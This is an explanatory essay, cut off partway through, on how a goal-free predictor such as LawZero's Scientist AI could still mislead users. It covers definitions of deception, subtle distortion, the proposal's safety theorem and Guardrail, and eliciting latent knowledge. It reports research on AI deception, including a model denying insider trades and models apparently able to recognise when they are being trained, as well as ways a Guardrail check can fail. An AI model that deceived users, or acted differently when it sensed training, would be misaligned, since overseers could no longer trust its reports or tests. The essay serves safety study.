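# How an AI that only explains the world could still mislead its users, and how that could be detected

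## What it means for an AI without goals to mislead

A non-agentic predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outputs probabilities or explanations without choosing them for their effects on the world. Some researchers want to build very capable systems of this kind as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals. The fullest current proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. Its supporters argue that a system with nothing to gain from a false belief has no reason to create one. That argument concerns motives, but an answer can also leave someone with a false belief unintentionally, and the harm to a person who acts on that belief is the same either way.

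### Agents, goals and predictors

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They divide agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal, as when a chess program favours winning over losing. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, and that removing its goals alone would therefore remove most of that risk.

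A weather model has some intelligence but no goals. It takes in readings of pressure, temperature and humidity and outputs a chance of rain. During training, engineers compare its outputs with the actual weather and adjust the model to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't depend on how people respond to the forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains its proposed predictor with a similar query. The input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05. LawZero wants the predictor to accept any statement that is either true or false, including statements about medicine and politics.

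Small choices in training can make it unclear whether a model has a goal. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier has no goal if its training only rewards it for putting high probability on what actually happened, but it does have a preference if the engineers give one class of outcome double weight. If the weather model's engineers counted errors on rainy days twice, because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, the best-scoring forecast for a day with a 20% chance of rain would be 33%. The model would overstate the chance of rain even though nothing in it represents getting soaked or carrying umbrellas.

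The idea of making AI safer by limiting it to answering questions is older than Scientist AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only through its answers. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle in their sense can be a full agent with its own goals. Since answers influence people, such an oracle would have reason to choose answers that served its goals, so the problem became how to control it.

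Scientist AI removes the goals as well as most of the ways of acting on the world. Its designers acknowledge that it resembles an oracle. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say the difference is in how the system is created. Earlier researchers imagined containing a superintelligence that already existed, whereas Bengio and colleagues would train the system in containment, which they argue makes it very unlikely to form preferences about the world outside.

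### What makes a probability a good one

Probabilities are harder to call true or false than ordinary statements. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not clearly wrong. One standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on about 70% of the days to which the model gives a 70% chance of rain. Bengio and colleagues illustrate failures of calibration with a football match. A professional pundit may sound less sure than the evidence warrants, to protect their reputation in case of an upset, while someone who knows nothing about football may be certain that the team with the star player will win. A listener who trusts either of them ends up with the wrong degree of confidence, even though only the pundit has a motive to misstate the odds.

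A stricter standard is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting set of probabilities (the prior) once the data are taken into account. Suppose that in some town it rains on 20 days out of every 100. A barometer there falls before 16 of the 20 rainy days, and also before 8 of the 80 dry ones. Someone who knows only the climate should put the chance of rain tomorrow at 20%, which is the prior. If the barometer has just fallen, tomorrow belongs to a group of 24 days, 16 of which bring rain, and the chance rises to about 67%. If it has not fallen, only 4 of the remaining 76 days bring rain, and the chance drops to about 5%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for the first case:

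P(rain | fall) = P(fall | rain) × P(rain) / P(fall) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

One forecaster in this town checks the barometer and announces a 67% or 5% chance of rain. Another ignores it and announces 20% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, the second because it rains on 20% of days. But after the barometer has fallen, the second forecaster's listeners think rain is unlikely when the evidence makes it likely. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts and guarantees little about any one of them, whereas the posterior is based on everything known about the particular day.

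Scientist AI is designed to approximate the Bayesian posterior. When Bengio and colleagues call their predictor honest, they mean that its outputs are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. They acknowledge that an honest predictor can still be wrong because of thin data, a bad prior or too little computing power. In the 2025 paper, they had already warned that even unbiased, well-calibrated inference does not rule out deception and bias, since a system can make calibrated predictions of what people would say and still give false answers about the world.

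### Lying, paltering, omission and error

Philosophers distinguish lying from other ways of leading a listener to believe something false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying, in which a speaker tells another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The definition depends on the speaker's belief, so someone who says the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons.

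Lying is only one way to create a false belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a recruiter who has found just one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants her to think she has rivals. The recruiter could lie and say that three other people would do just as well. The recruiter could instead palter, which means misleading with true statements, by telling Claire that more than 100 people applied and the ten strongest came for interviews. Claire will probably draw the wrong conclusion. Or, if Claire remarks that there must be many good candidates, the recruiter could mislead her by omission and keep quiet.

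The recruiter wants Claire to be wrong in all of these cases, but in two examples that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, nobody wants the listener to be wrong. In the first, Steffi has the date of a philosophy talk wrong, so she tells Paul that there is no talk on Friday, and he believes her. In the second, she tells him that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. He is mistaken even though what Steffi believes and says is true. Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi has deceived him. Many of them use "deceive" only for intentional acts and "mislead" for both intended and unintended cases.

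The broader word, "mislead", suits machines better. To mislead someone is to leave them with a less accurate belief than the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends it. An AI system with an accurate model of the world can mislead its users with an accurate sentence, as Steffi misleads Paul.

### Whether deception needs intent

Whether a predictor without goals can *deceive* depends heavily on the definition. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers relax the requirement that the deceiver know or believe it to be false. On their view, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. This looser definition still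 requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally.

Several AI researchers have applied this to machines. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) requires an output that misrepresents what the system knows, an intent to mislead, and an objective that the misleading serves, though the objective may come from outside the system. He also proposes a way to look for the intent. Suppose a model has profited in a simulated stock market by trading on insider information. If it tends to deny trades it made, which protects the profit, but has no similar tendency to admit trades it never made, then the advantage of misleading probably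 plays some part in its answers. If it tended to answer falsely in both cases, it would simply be inaccurate.

Bengio and colleagues define deception as the ability to mislead in order to achieve one's goals. Under this definition and others like it, a predictor without goals cannot deceive, so the open question is whether training really does produce a system without goals.

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception without requiring intent, as systematically inducing false beliefs in others for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. In a summary of their survey, Park and colleagues add that a system can deceive without literal beliefs or goals if it regularly produces false beliefs because it is optimising for something besides truth. One of their cases is imitative deception, in which a language model trained to mimic human writing repeats common misconceptions,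 such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis.

Bengio and colleagues use a language model trained only to match human text as an example of a system that is not goal-directed, but Park and colleagues count the same sort of system as a deceiver. A weather model trained purely for accuracy would not count as a deceiver under Park and colleagues' definition either, even if its errors all ran in one direction, because its training rewarded the truth. Under that definition, whether an AI without goals can deceive depends on what its training rewarded.

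Shkolnikov considers this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a given output. He illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second determines whether it admits the trade to the user. One run in four ends with a trade and no admission, which looks like a cover-up, although nothing in the machine selected the report for its effect on anyone. The example shows that a deceptive-looking output is weak evidence of a deceptive mechanism, and that a user can form a false belief without a deceiver having caused it.

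A definition of deception that leaves out intent can still be narrow. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets mental states aside but requires that the false belief lead people to act in ways that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids the word "intent" because researchers do not yet know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, but it describes deception as typically benefiting the deceiver and treats plain factual error separately. It is hard to say what would benefit a weather model, but its forecasts can still give users false beliefs, so it is better to test whether such a system misleads than whether it deceives.

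### Overt deception and subtle distortion

Some misleading answers leave more evidence than others. Overt deception means stating something false that the speaker believes is false, or that the system's own internal information marks as false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, uses a similar condition, that an agent deceives only if it privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else about them. Investigators can therefore look for a contradiction between the output and either the facts or the system's internal activity, without having to settle whether the system intended anything.

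Subtle distortion is a small bias, omission, selection or framing that misleads without any plainly false statement. It comes in at least five forms, which an imaginary blood-pressure drug can illustrate:

- **Slight miscalibration.** Of the claims about the drug to which the system assigns 80%, only 72% turn out true.
- **Selection among true facts.** The answer describes the six trials in which the drug worked and leaves out the four in which it did not.
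- **Framing.** The answer gives the drug's side effect as "double the risk", when the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.
- **Overgeneralisation.** A trial on men under forty becomes "the drug lowers blood pressure".
- **Withheld knowledge.** Asked about use in pregnancy, the system returns no estimate, although its internal information points strongly to harm.

A person who misleads with true statements would use selection or framing, and withheld knowledge is the machine counterpart of omission. Miscalibration and overgeneralisation look more like honest mistakes. But in a system without goals, all five can come from ordinary features of the training data or the scoring rule, as with the weather model whose engineers counted rainy days twice. The forms can also combine, so an answer that cites only the favourable trials and then generalises from them is further from the truth than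 an answer with just one of those faults.

### Measuring how far an answer misleads

In all of these cases, the extent to which an answer misled a reader is the gap between how strongly they believe a claim after reading the answer and how strongly they would believe it after seeing all the available evidence. In the town with the barometer, a reader who hears "20%" on a day after the barometer has fallen, and who would have settled on 67% after seeing the full record, is off by 47 percentage points. If the forecaster announces 67% and the day stays dry, the gap is zero, so the reader was unlucky but not misled.

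Because this method measures the reader rather than the text, it detects both Paul's mistake about the Lewis talk and palters in which every sentence would pass a fact-check. It doesn't require a theory of how the AI works internally. Using the same reader on both sides of the comparison also prevents differences in people's starting opinions from being mistaken for effects of the answer.

This comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody can read all the evidence on a serious question. An experimenter has to use a substitute, such as the complete document behind a summary. People also misread complete documents, so the belief used for comparison can itself be poor. Every short answer also leaves some gap between what the reader believes and what the evidence supports. A forecast of 50% after the barometer has fallen would move a reader up from the town's usual 20% but leave them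 17 points short of the correct 67%. One such gap is little evidence about the system that produced it, since brevity alone could account for it. Gaps in the same direction over hundreds of answers, such as always towards calling drugs safe, are a bias, even when each is too small for any single reader to notice.

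## The argument that a predictor without goals would be honest

A bias in the same direction across hundreds of answers needs a cause, which in an AI agent could be a goal that false beliefs would serve. Bengio and colleagues argue that they can train a predictor so that it never acquires such a goal, and that the same training moves its probabilities towards what the evidence supports. They described the plan without equations in 2025 and followed it in July 2026 with a formal version, which includes a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

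The 2025 plan has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 version, one predictor supplies all the probabilities. An Explainer proposes statements for the predictor to evaluate, and a Guardrail determines whether the system releases its answers.

### Recording who said what

Human text is awkward training material for a system meant to report the truth, because people write to persuade and entertain, and are often wrong. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on that text would repeat the claim, and each additional copy of the claim in its training data would make the fault harder to correct afterwards.

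Bengio and colleagues' remedy is contextualization, which means rewriting the training data to distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". The 2026 paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The rewritten data would record that the FAQ stated this in 2025. That record is true whatever the shape of the Earth. A million records like it would teach the predictor a lot about flat-Earthers without necessarily changing its estimate of the planet's shape. The source and date also help the predictor learn which sources are reliable.

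Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements go into the data as plain facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that someone said something. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a particular person said hello.

This sorting matters because the predictor, in the paper's mathematics, treats every record in its data as certain. If a false claim were filed as a fact, the predictor could never treat it as doubtful. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Few people would dispute that statement, but it is a conclusion from many studies, and somebody has to decide which other conclusions are equally secure. Bengio and colleagues want the sorting to be conservative, with most ordinary sources treated as communication acts. They expect rare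 errors and suggest data-quality checks to find them. They have specified what the sorting procedure must achieve but have not yet provided a finished algorithm.

### Working out whether a claim is true

Bengio and colleagues treat truth as a latent variable so that the predictor doesn't learn only what people would say. Nobody observes a latent variable directly, but the predictor infers it because it would explain the data. Whenever the data show that an author wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons. The predictor then has to give X a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the truth of X helps explain the data.

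Suppose a predictor starts with a 50% probability that a drug lowers blood pressure, and that medical writers are twice as likely to make this claim if it is true as if it is false. If three writers make it independently, the odds double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. If two of them copied the third, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability should be 67%. The words may be identical in both cases, which is a good reason to record who wrote each statement and when.

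The predictor might learn to use "X is true" to mean something closer to "respectable sources say X", which would fit much of the data about as well as the ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because that gives a more compact explanation. One fact about a chemical compound can explain both laboratory readings and what many people have written about it in many languages, whereas an account based only on what people tend to say needs a separate explanation for each context. They present this as an assumption that experimenters should test. It seems safest in fields with plenty of measurements, such as chemistry, and less safe where almost all the evidence is testimony, as with the motives of a dead politician.

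### Training towards the posterior

During training, a score called J measures how far the predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. J is zero if every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise, so exactly one set of answers is perfect. Those answers depend only on the data and the prior, which is meant to be broad and to favour theories with short descriptions. A predictor that reached a score of zero could not give a different answer to please a user.

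In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer because it brings the predictor closer to its one correct solution. By contrast, they cited evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

No real predictor will match the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the gap shrinks towards zero on nearly all the questions the system will face, and they prove from this that confident errors become rare. They define a confident error using an adjustable margin. With a margin of 10%, the predictor makes one if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%.

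A predictor that answers 60% when the posterior is 80% makes no confident error in this sense, but a user who trusts it will be off by 20 percentage points. The underlying assumption implies that such gaps eventually close, but the paper does not estimate how much training that would take. The result is also about the share of questions that go wrong, so a partly trained predictor could still be badly overconfident on a few unusual ones.

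### Keeping consequences out of training

A predictor can fit its data well and still acquire a slant if its developers let the effects of its answers influence training. For example, a company might train two equally accurate versions of a predictor, release each to half of its customers for a month, and keep the version that sold more subscriptions. The company gave neither version a goal, but it selected for answers that sell subscriptions. After many rounds, the version it keeps might well flatter its users.

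Consequence-invariance requires that training never favour a predictor because of the effects its released predictions would have. This applies to the scoring rule, each adjustment during training and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since what would happen after a forecast is published is a question about the world like any other. This is also true of forecasts that come true because someone announced them, though they need special treatment. If LawZero later observes the effects of an answer, it can add them to the data for a future training run as ordinary observations.

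Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. They swap future events that the prior treats as equally likely, and check that training would treat the predictor the same way after the swap. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. If the swap exchanges up and down, a predictor that passes the test cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged.

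The mathematical requirement is strong, and the paper says it is difficult to verify by watching what a system does. The paper also leaves open exactly how the requirement relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. Even a perfect guarantee would rule out only one cause of bias. A predictor whose training ignored consequences completely could still be wrong in the same direction every time, because of a gap in its data or a shortcut in how it learned.

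### The Explainer and the Guardrail

Hard questions often need reasoning in steps, so the design includes an Explainer, which proposes the statements used to support and explain a probability. Asked whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, it might propose the statement "the drug blocks a certain enzyme". Suppose the predictor gives that statement a 70% probability, and puts the chance that the drug works at 90% if it blocks the enzyme and 20% if it does not. The combined probability that the drug works is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The full system would average over several sets of such statements.

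The Explainer decides which statements to consider, and the predictor supplies every probability. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore require less neutrality from the Explainer, which they call a generator. In their view, it can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral predictor evaluates them. They compare this to systems in computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers a proof and a simpler, trusted verifier checks it. The comparison fits less well when the Explainer misleads by omission, since the predictor can only evaluate the statements it receives.

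The Guardrail is a check that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. The system's designers decide which outcomes count as harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the designated harms. The system returns "noprediction" instead of the figure.

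LawZero does not say how likely the harm would be without the answer, but the decision depends on it. The 2026 paper compares the two risks using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 5%, the increase would be:

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −0.85 + 2.94 ≈ 2.1

Releasing the answer would therefore make the odds of harm about eight times higher. If the chance of harm were already 0.29, perhaps because the user had a working recipe, the increase would be only about 0.05. A Guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer in the first situation but release it if the user already had the recipe.

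The comparison assumes that not answering is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where not answering has its own risks. A doctor who urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact could be worse off with no answer. But the doctor would at least know that the answer was missing, whereas they couldn't tell from an incomplete answer that it left out half of the relevant trials.

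### The safety theorem

The theorem is about the chance that training goes wrong. The designers specify a harmful event H and a limit on how much the system may raise the log-odds of H over its whole period of use. A predictor is dangerous if using it would exceed that limit even with the Guardrail in place. Training begins from random settings and involves further randomness along the way, so different runs produce different predictors. At every stage of training:

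P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group all possible predictors into bands by their score on J, so the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random settings from which training begins. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

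The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no starting value is larger than R_shell, so the average over the bands is at most C_bad times R_shell. The reasoning is sound, but it works for any finite C_bad, however large. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

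The case for safety therefore depends on reasons to think both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and only a tiny share of the ways to be wrong have that pattern. They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They acknowledge that they have not formally shown that R_shell is small for any specific scenario.

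| Claim | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite and training stays within the range of predictors possible at the start |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| Confident errors become rare | Proved, if the predictor converges on the posterior |
| The predictor converges on the posterior | Assumed |
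| Facts dominate the explanations, and statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| With the exact posterior, the Guardrail would keep the total risk within the limit | Assumed |

The assumption in the last row is needed because the Guardrail judges answers one at a time, and small risks can accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. The Guardrail would release all of them. If their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

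### Ten thousand errors or one shared bias

The paper illustrates the rarity of dangerous predictors with a chatbot for mental health. The predictor serves as a Guardrail that checks the chatbot's replies, and H is severe psychological harm to a group of initially healthy users. The authors suppose that such harm would come from gradual influence over many exchanges, each of which the Guardrail wrongly judges to be safe. With 100 critical exchanges for each of 100 users, the Guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1 in 100 predictors makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is:

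(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

But a single flaw could cause all of these errors. For example, the predictor might underestimate the harm done by warm, encouraging replies, and all 10,000 replies might be warm and encouraging. If 1 in 100 predictors has that flaw, then roughly 1 in 100 makes all 10,000 errors. If the harm required ten independent flaws, each present in 1 in 100 predictors, only 1 in 10^20 predictors would have all ten. The probability of the harm therefore depends far more on how many separate flaws it requires than on how many conversations it involves.

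Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole dangerous pattern, however their errors are related. If the predictors shared a bias, the theorem would therefore still hold, but its bound would be much weaker.

An appendix to the paper addresses correlated errors more directly by replacing the raw count of errors with the effective number of independent ones. In the simplest case, the predictors in a band are treated as points spread evenly over a sphere in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of a predictor's squared error falls in those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% does is below 10^−31,000. According to the appendix, this protection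 can collapse if the points are not evenly spread, particularly if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little change in their score. A shared bias that barely affects the training score would be an error of this kind.

Scientist AI is likely to repeat the same error across many questions because its design depends on reusing what the predictor learns. It must make forecasts using the same causal mechanisms that explain past events, and it is supposed to learn a single meaning for each claim across sources and languages. This reuse could let it handle questions unlike any in its data, but it would also spread a mistake about a mechanism to new questions.

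The paper's answer is that training must give substantial weight to questions about safety, so a predictor that got many of them wrong would score worse and tend to fall in a different band. This is reasonable for large biases, since training pushes predictors out of the worse bands. It helps the main theorem less than it might seem to, because R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in *any* band, including the bad ones. A sharper version in the appendix weights each band by the chance that training has reached it. Neither version does much about a small bias, which barely affects the score but can still push risk estimates below the Guardrail's threshold.

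To test the claim that R_shell is small, the paper proposes training predictors in separate runs from many random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many in a narrow band of scores would disprove the claim for that harm, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them. Networks with random settings almost never score as well as trained ones, so ordinary sampling would reveal little about the bands where training ends. The paper suggests instead using methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are. For C_bad, it suggests testing whether quantities that guide training, such as the size of each adjustment, can predict which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous.

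### What the guarantee leaves out

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes would include many of the slightly miscalibrated answers that a real predictor might give.

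Gaps in the data are a separate problem, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior. If nobody has recorded a drug's rare side effect, the posterior may give it a very low probability, and a predictor that exactly matches the posterior counts as accurate. Its users can still get hurt, even though they are not misled in the sense of believing something the available evidence contradicts.

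Skewed data are more complicated. Suppose a drug company publishes its successful trials of a drug but not the failed ones. The paper's model includes variables that represent which statements end up in the data, so an ideal predictor could infer that some failed trials are probably missing and lower its estimate of the drug's benefits. Whether a real predictor would do so depends on how much it has learned about publishing habits. The paper excludes data that someone has deliberately arranged to produce a harmful result.

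The theorem also does not cover agentic systems built on top of the predictor. An agent might propose thousands of plans and carry out whichever one the predictor rates as safe and effective. Even if the predictor's errors were random, this search would tend to find plans whose risks the predictor had underestimated. LawZero is working on agentic extensions, and the 2026 paper leaves their safety to later research. It also leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

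The most important omission here is subtle distortion. This argument covers only harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance and that need large or numerous errors. Leaving a million readers five percentage points too confident in a drug is not that kind of harm. The designers could try defining H as "users end up with less accurate beliefs than the evidence supports", but a single slight bias could cause that, so there would be no reason to expect R_shell to be small. Protection against small distortions has to come from the argument about accuracy, which applies only with enough data and computing power.

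### Whether the predictor can check itself

The Guardrail relies on the predictor it is supposed to check. If the predictor has learned too little about how people misuse toxins, it may underestimate the danger of telling someone how to make one.

The theorem accounts for this. To decide whether a predictor counts as dangerous, Bengio and colleagues run the Guardrail on the predictor's own flawed estimates and use the posterior to judge the resulting risk. They argue that predictors whose Guardrails fail throughout a long, harmful sequence are rare, rather than assuming that the Guardrail works, so the question is again one of shared bias.

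Comparing the risks of releasing and withholding an answer also cancels out some errors. Suppose a predictor underestimates the log-odds of harm by 1 in both cases. In the toxin example, its estimate of the risk with the answer would fall from 30% to 14%, and its estimate without the answer would fall from the assumed 5% to about 2%. The difference in log-odds would still be 2.1, so the Guardrail would still block the answer. A bias in estimating the effect of the answer itself would not cancel out. If the predictor put the risk at 5.2% with the answer and 5% without it, the log-odds would increase by only about 0.04, and the answer would pass a threshold of 0.1.

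The Explainer provides another check by breaking a risk estimate into statements. The predictor has to give each statement a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false reassurance then has to be consistent with many other answers, and people can read the reasoning. The design also calls for cautious thresholds. If a question could have a dangerous meaning, that possibility should raise the estimated risk.

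These measures should catch many isolated errors, and they would make a hidden plan harder to sustain. They are much weaker against a gap in the data. If the predictor has never learned that a certain kind of advice is harmful, its answer, its explanation and its estimate of the risk can all agree and all be wrong. Finding that error requires evidence from outside the system. Even with perfect estimates, the Guardrail would not withhold a slightly slanted answer if the slant did not affect the risk of any designated harm.

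### Criticisms of the proposal

One critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, doubts that removing the system's goals would make it safe. If a user asked it how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. Anyone who followed those steps would face the danger that Scientist AI was meant to avoid. The Guardrail could block this answer if its designers had listed the harm in advance and the predictor linked the answer to that harm. The 2026 paper says that choosing the right harms is a very difficult question, which it leaves unresolved.

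The critic also argues that a system cannot learn causes without acting. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations, but more data of the same kind may not. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on such assumptions would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

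The objection is partly right. Scientist AI could learn from past experiments, and Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and other scientific measurements in its data. But it could not settle a question if no one had done the right experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system would average over both and would have no drive to find out which is correct. That limits its usefulness, but an answer that reflects the uncertainty would not mislead anyone.

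The critic also predicts that Scientist AI would fall behind systems that can seek out information for themselves. LawZero plans to put searches and other actions in separate code that people can audit, and to keep the predictor free of goals. This might narrow the gap, but it also makes the whole system more like an agent, and the theorem applies only to the predictor.

### What LawZero has built and tested

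In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was underway and they were testing each component as they went. They said that getting accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a particular forecast was an open problem. In July, the formal paper still presented contextualization as a set of requirements and listed tests of its main assumptions as future work. One suggested test would ask the predictor both whether a claim is true and whether someone said it, to see if it distinguishes the two. Another would check whether its probabilities stay the same when the experimenters paraphrase or translate a claim.

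Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and called them essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development.

The one experiment listed on LawZero's research page tested existing language models. Researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed a particular sentence, and then asked the model which sentence had been affected. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of interference. Because developers sometimes switch off parts of a model during training, the researchers suggest that a model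 might be able to recognise when it is being trained. That matters for anyone who uses tests to predict a model's behaviour, but the experiment did not measure whether a Scientist AI predictor gives accurate probabilities.

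## Answering what people would say instead of what is true

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead people if its probabilities are about something other than what they asked. Suppose 80% of web pages about a herbal remedy say it cures colds, although trials have shown it does not. A language model that assigns an 80% chance to "yes" as the answer to "Does it cure colds?" is exactly right about the web pages. But someone with a cold will probably read the 80% as the chance that the remedy works.

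The designers of Scientist AI acknowledged in 2025 that it could answer with what people would say instead of what is true. Instructing a model to "only make true statements" does not help much, because people who have promised to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes, so an accurate prediction of what they write next will include some falsehoods. Researchers use the term eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the general problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred to be true, rather than what a person would believe or say.

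### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. A diamond sits in a vault whose defences are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes in the current picture from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video the camera would record next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video would look good to a person.

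A video of a diamond on its pedestal looks good whether or not the diamond is real. Some of the sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict the video correctly then, the predictor probably has to represent the fake or the picture somewhere in its calculations, and the owner wants that information. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

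The same problem can arise without a thief or a search for plans. A predictor trained on hospital records might infer from a faint pattern in blood tests that a drug is damaging patients' kidneys, while doctors reading the same records notice nothing. If someone asks whether the drug is safe for the kidneys, the predictor could answer from the pattern or give the answer the doctors would give.

### Two reporters with the same score

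Christiano and colleagues add a "reporter" to the vault's predictor. The reporter is a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in scenes they cannot follow.

Training could produce either of two very different reporters. Let z be everything the predictor has inferred about the situation, v the predicted video and a the actions:

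direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

The direct translator (T) converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator (H) ignores most of those inferences and works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

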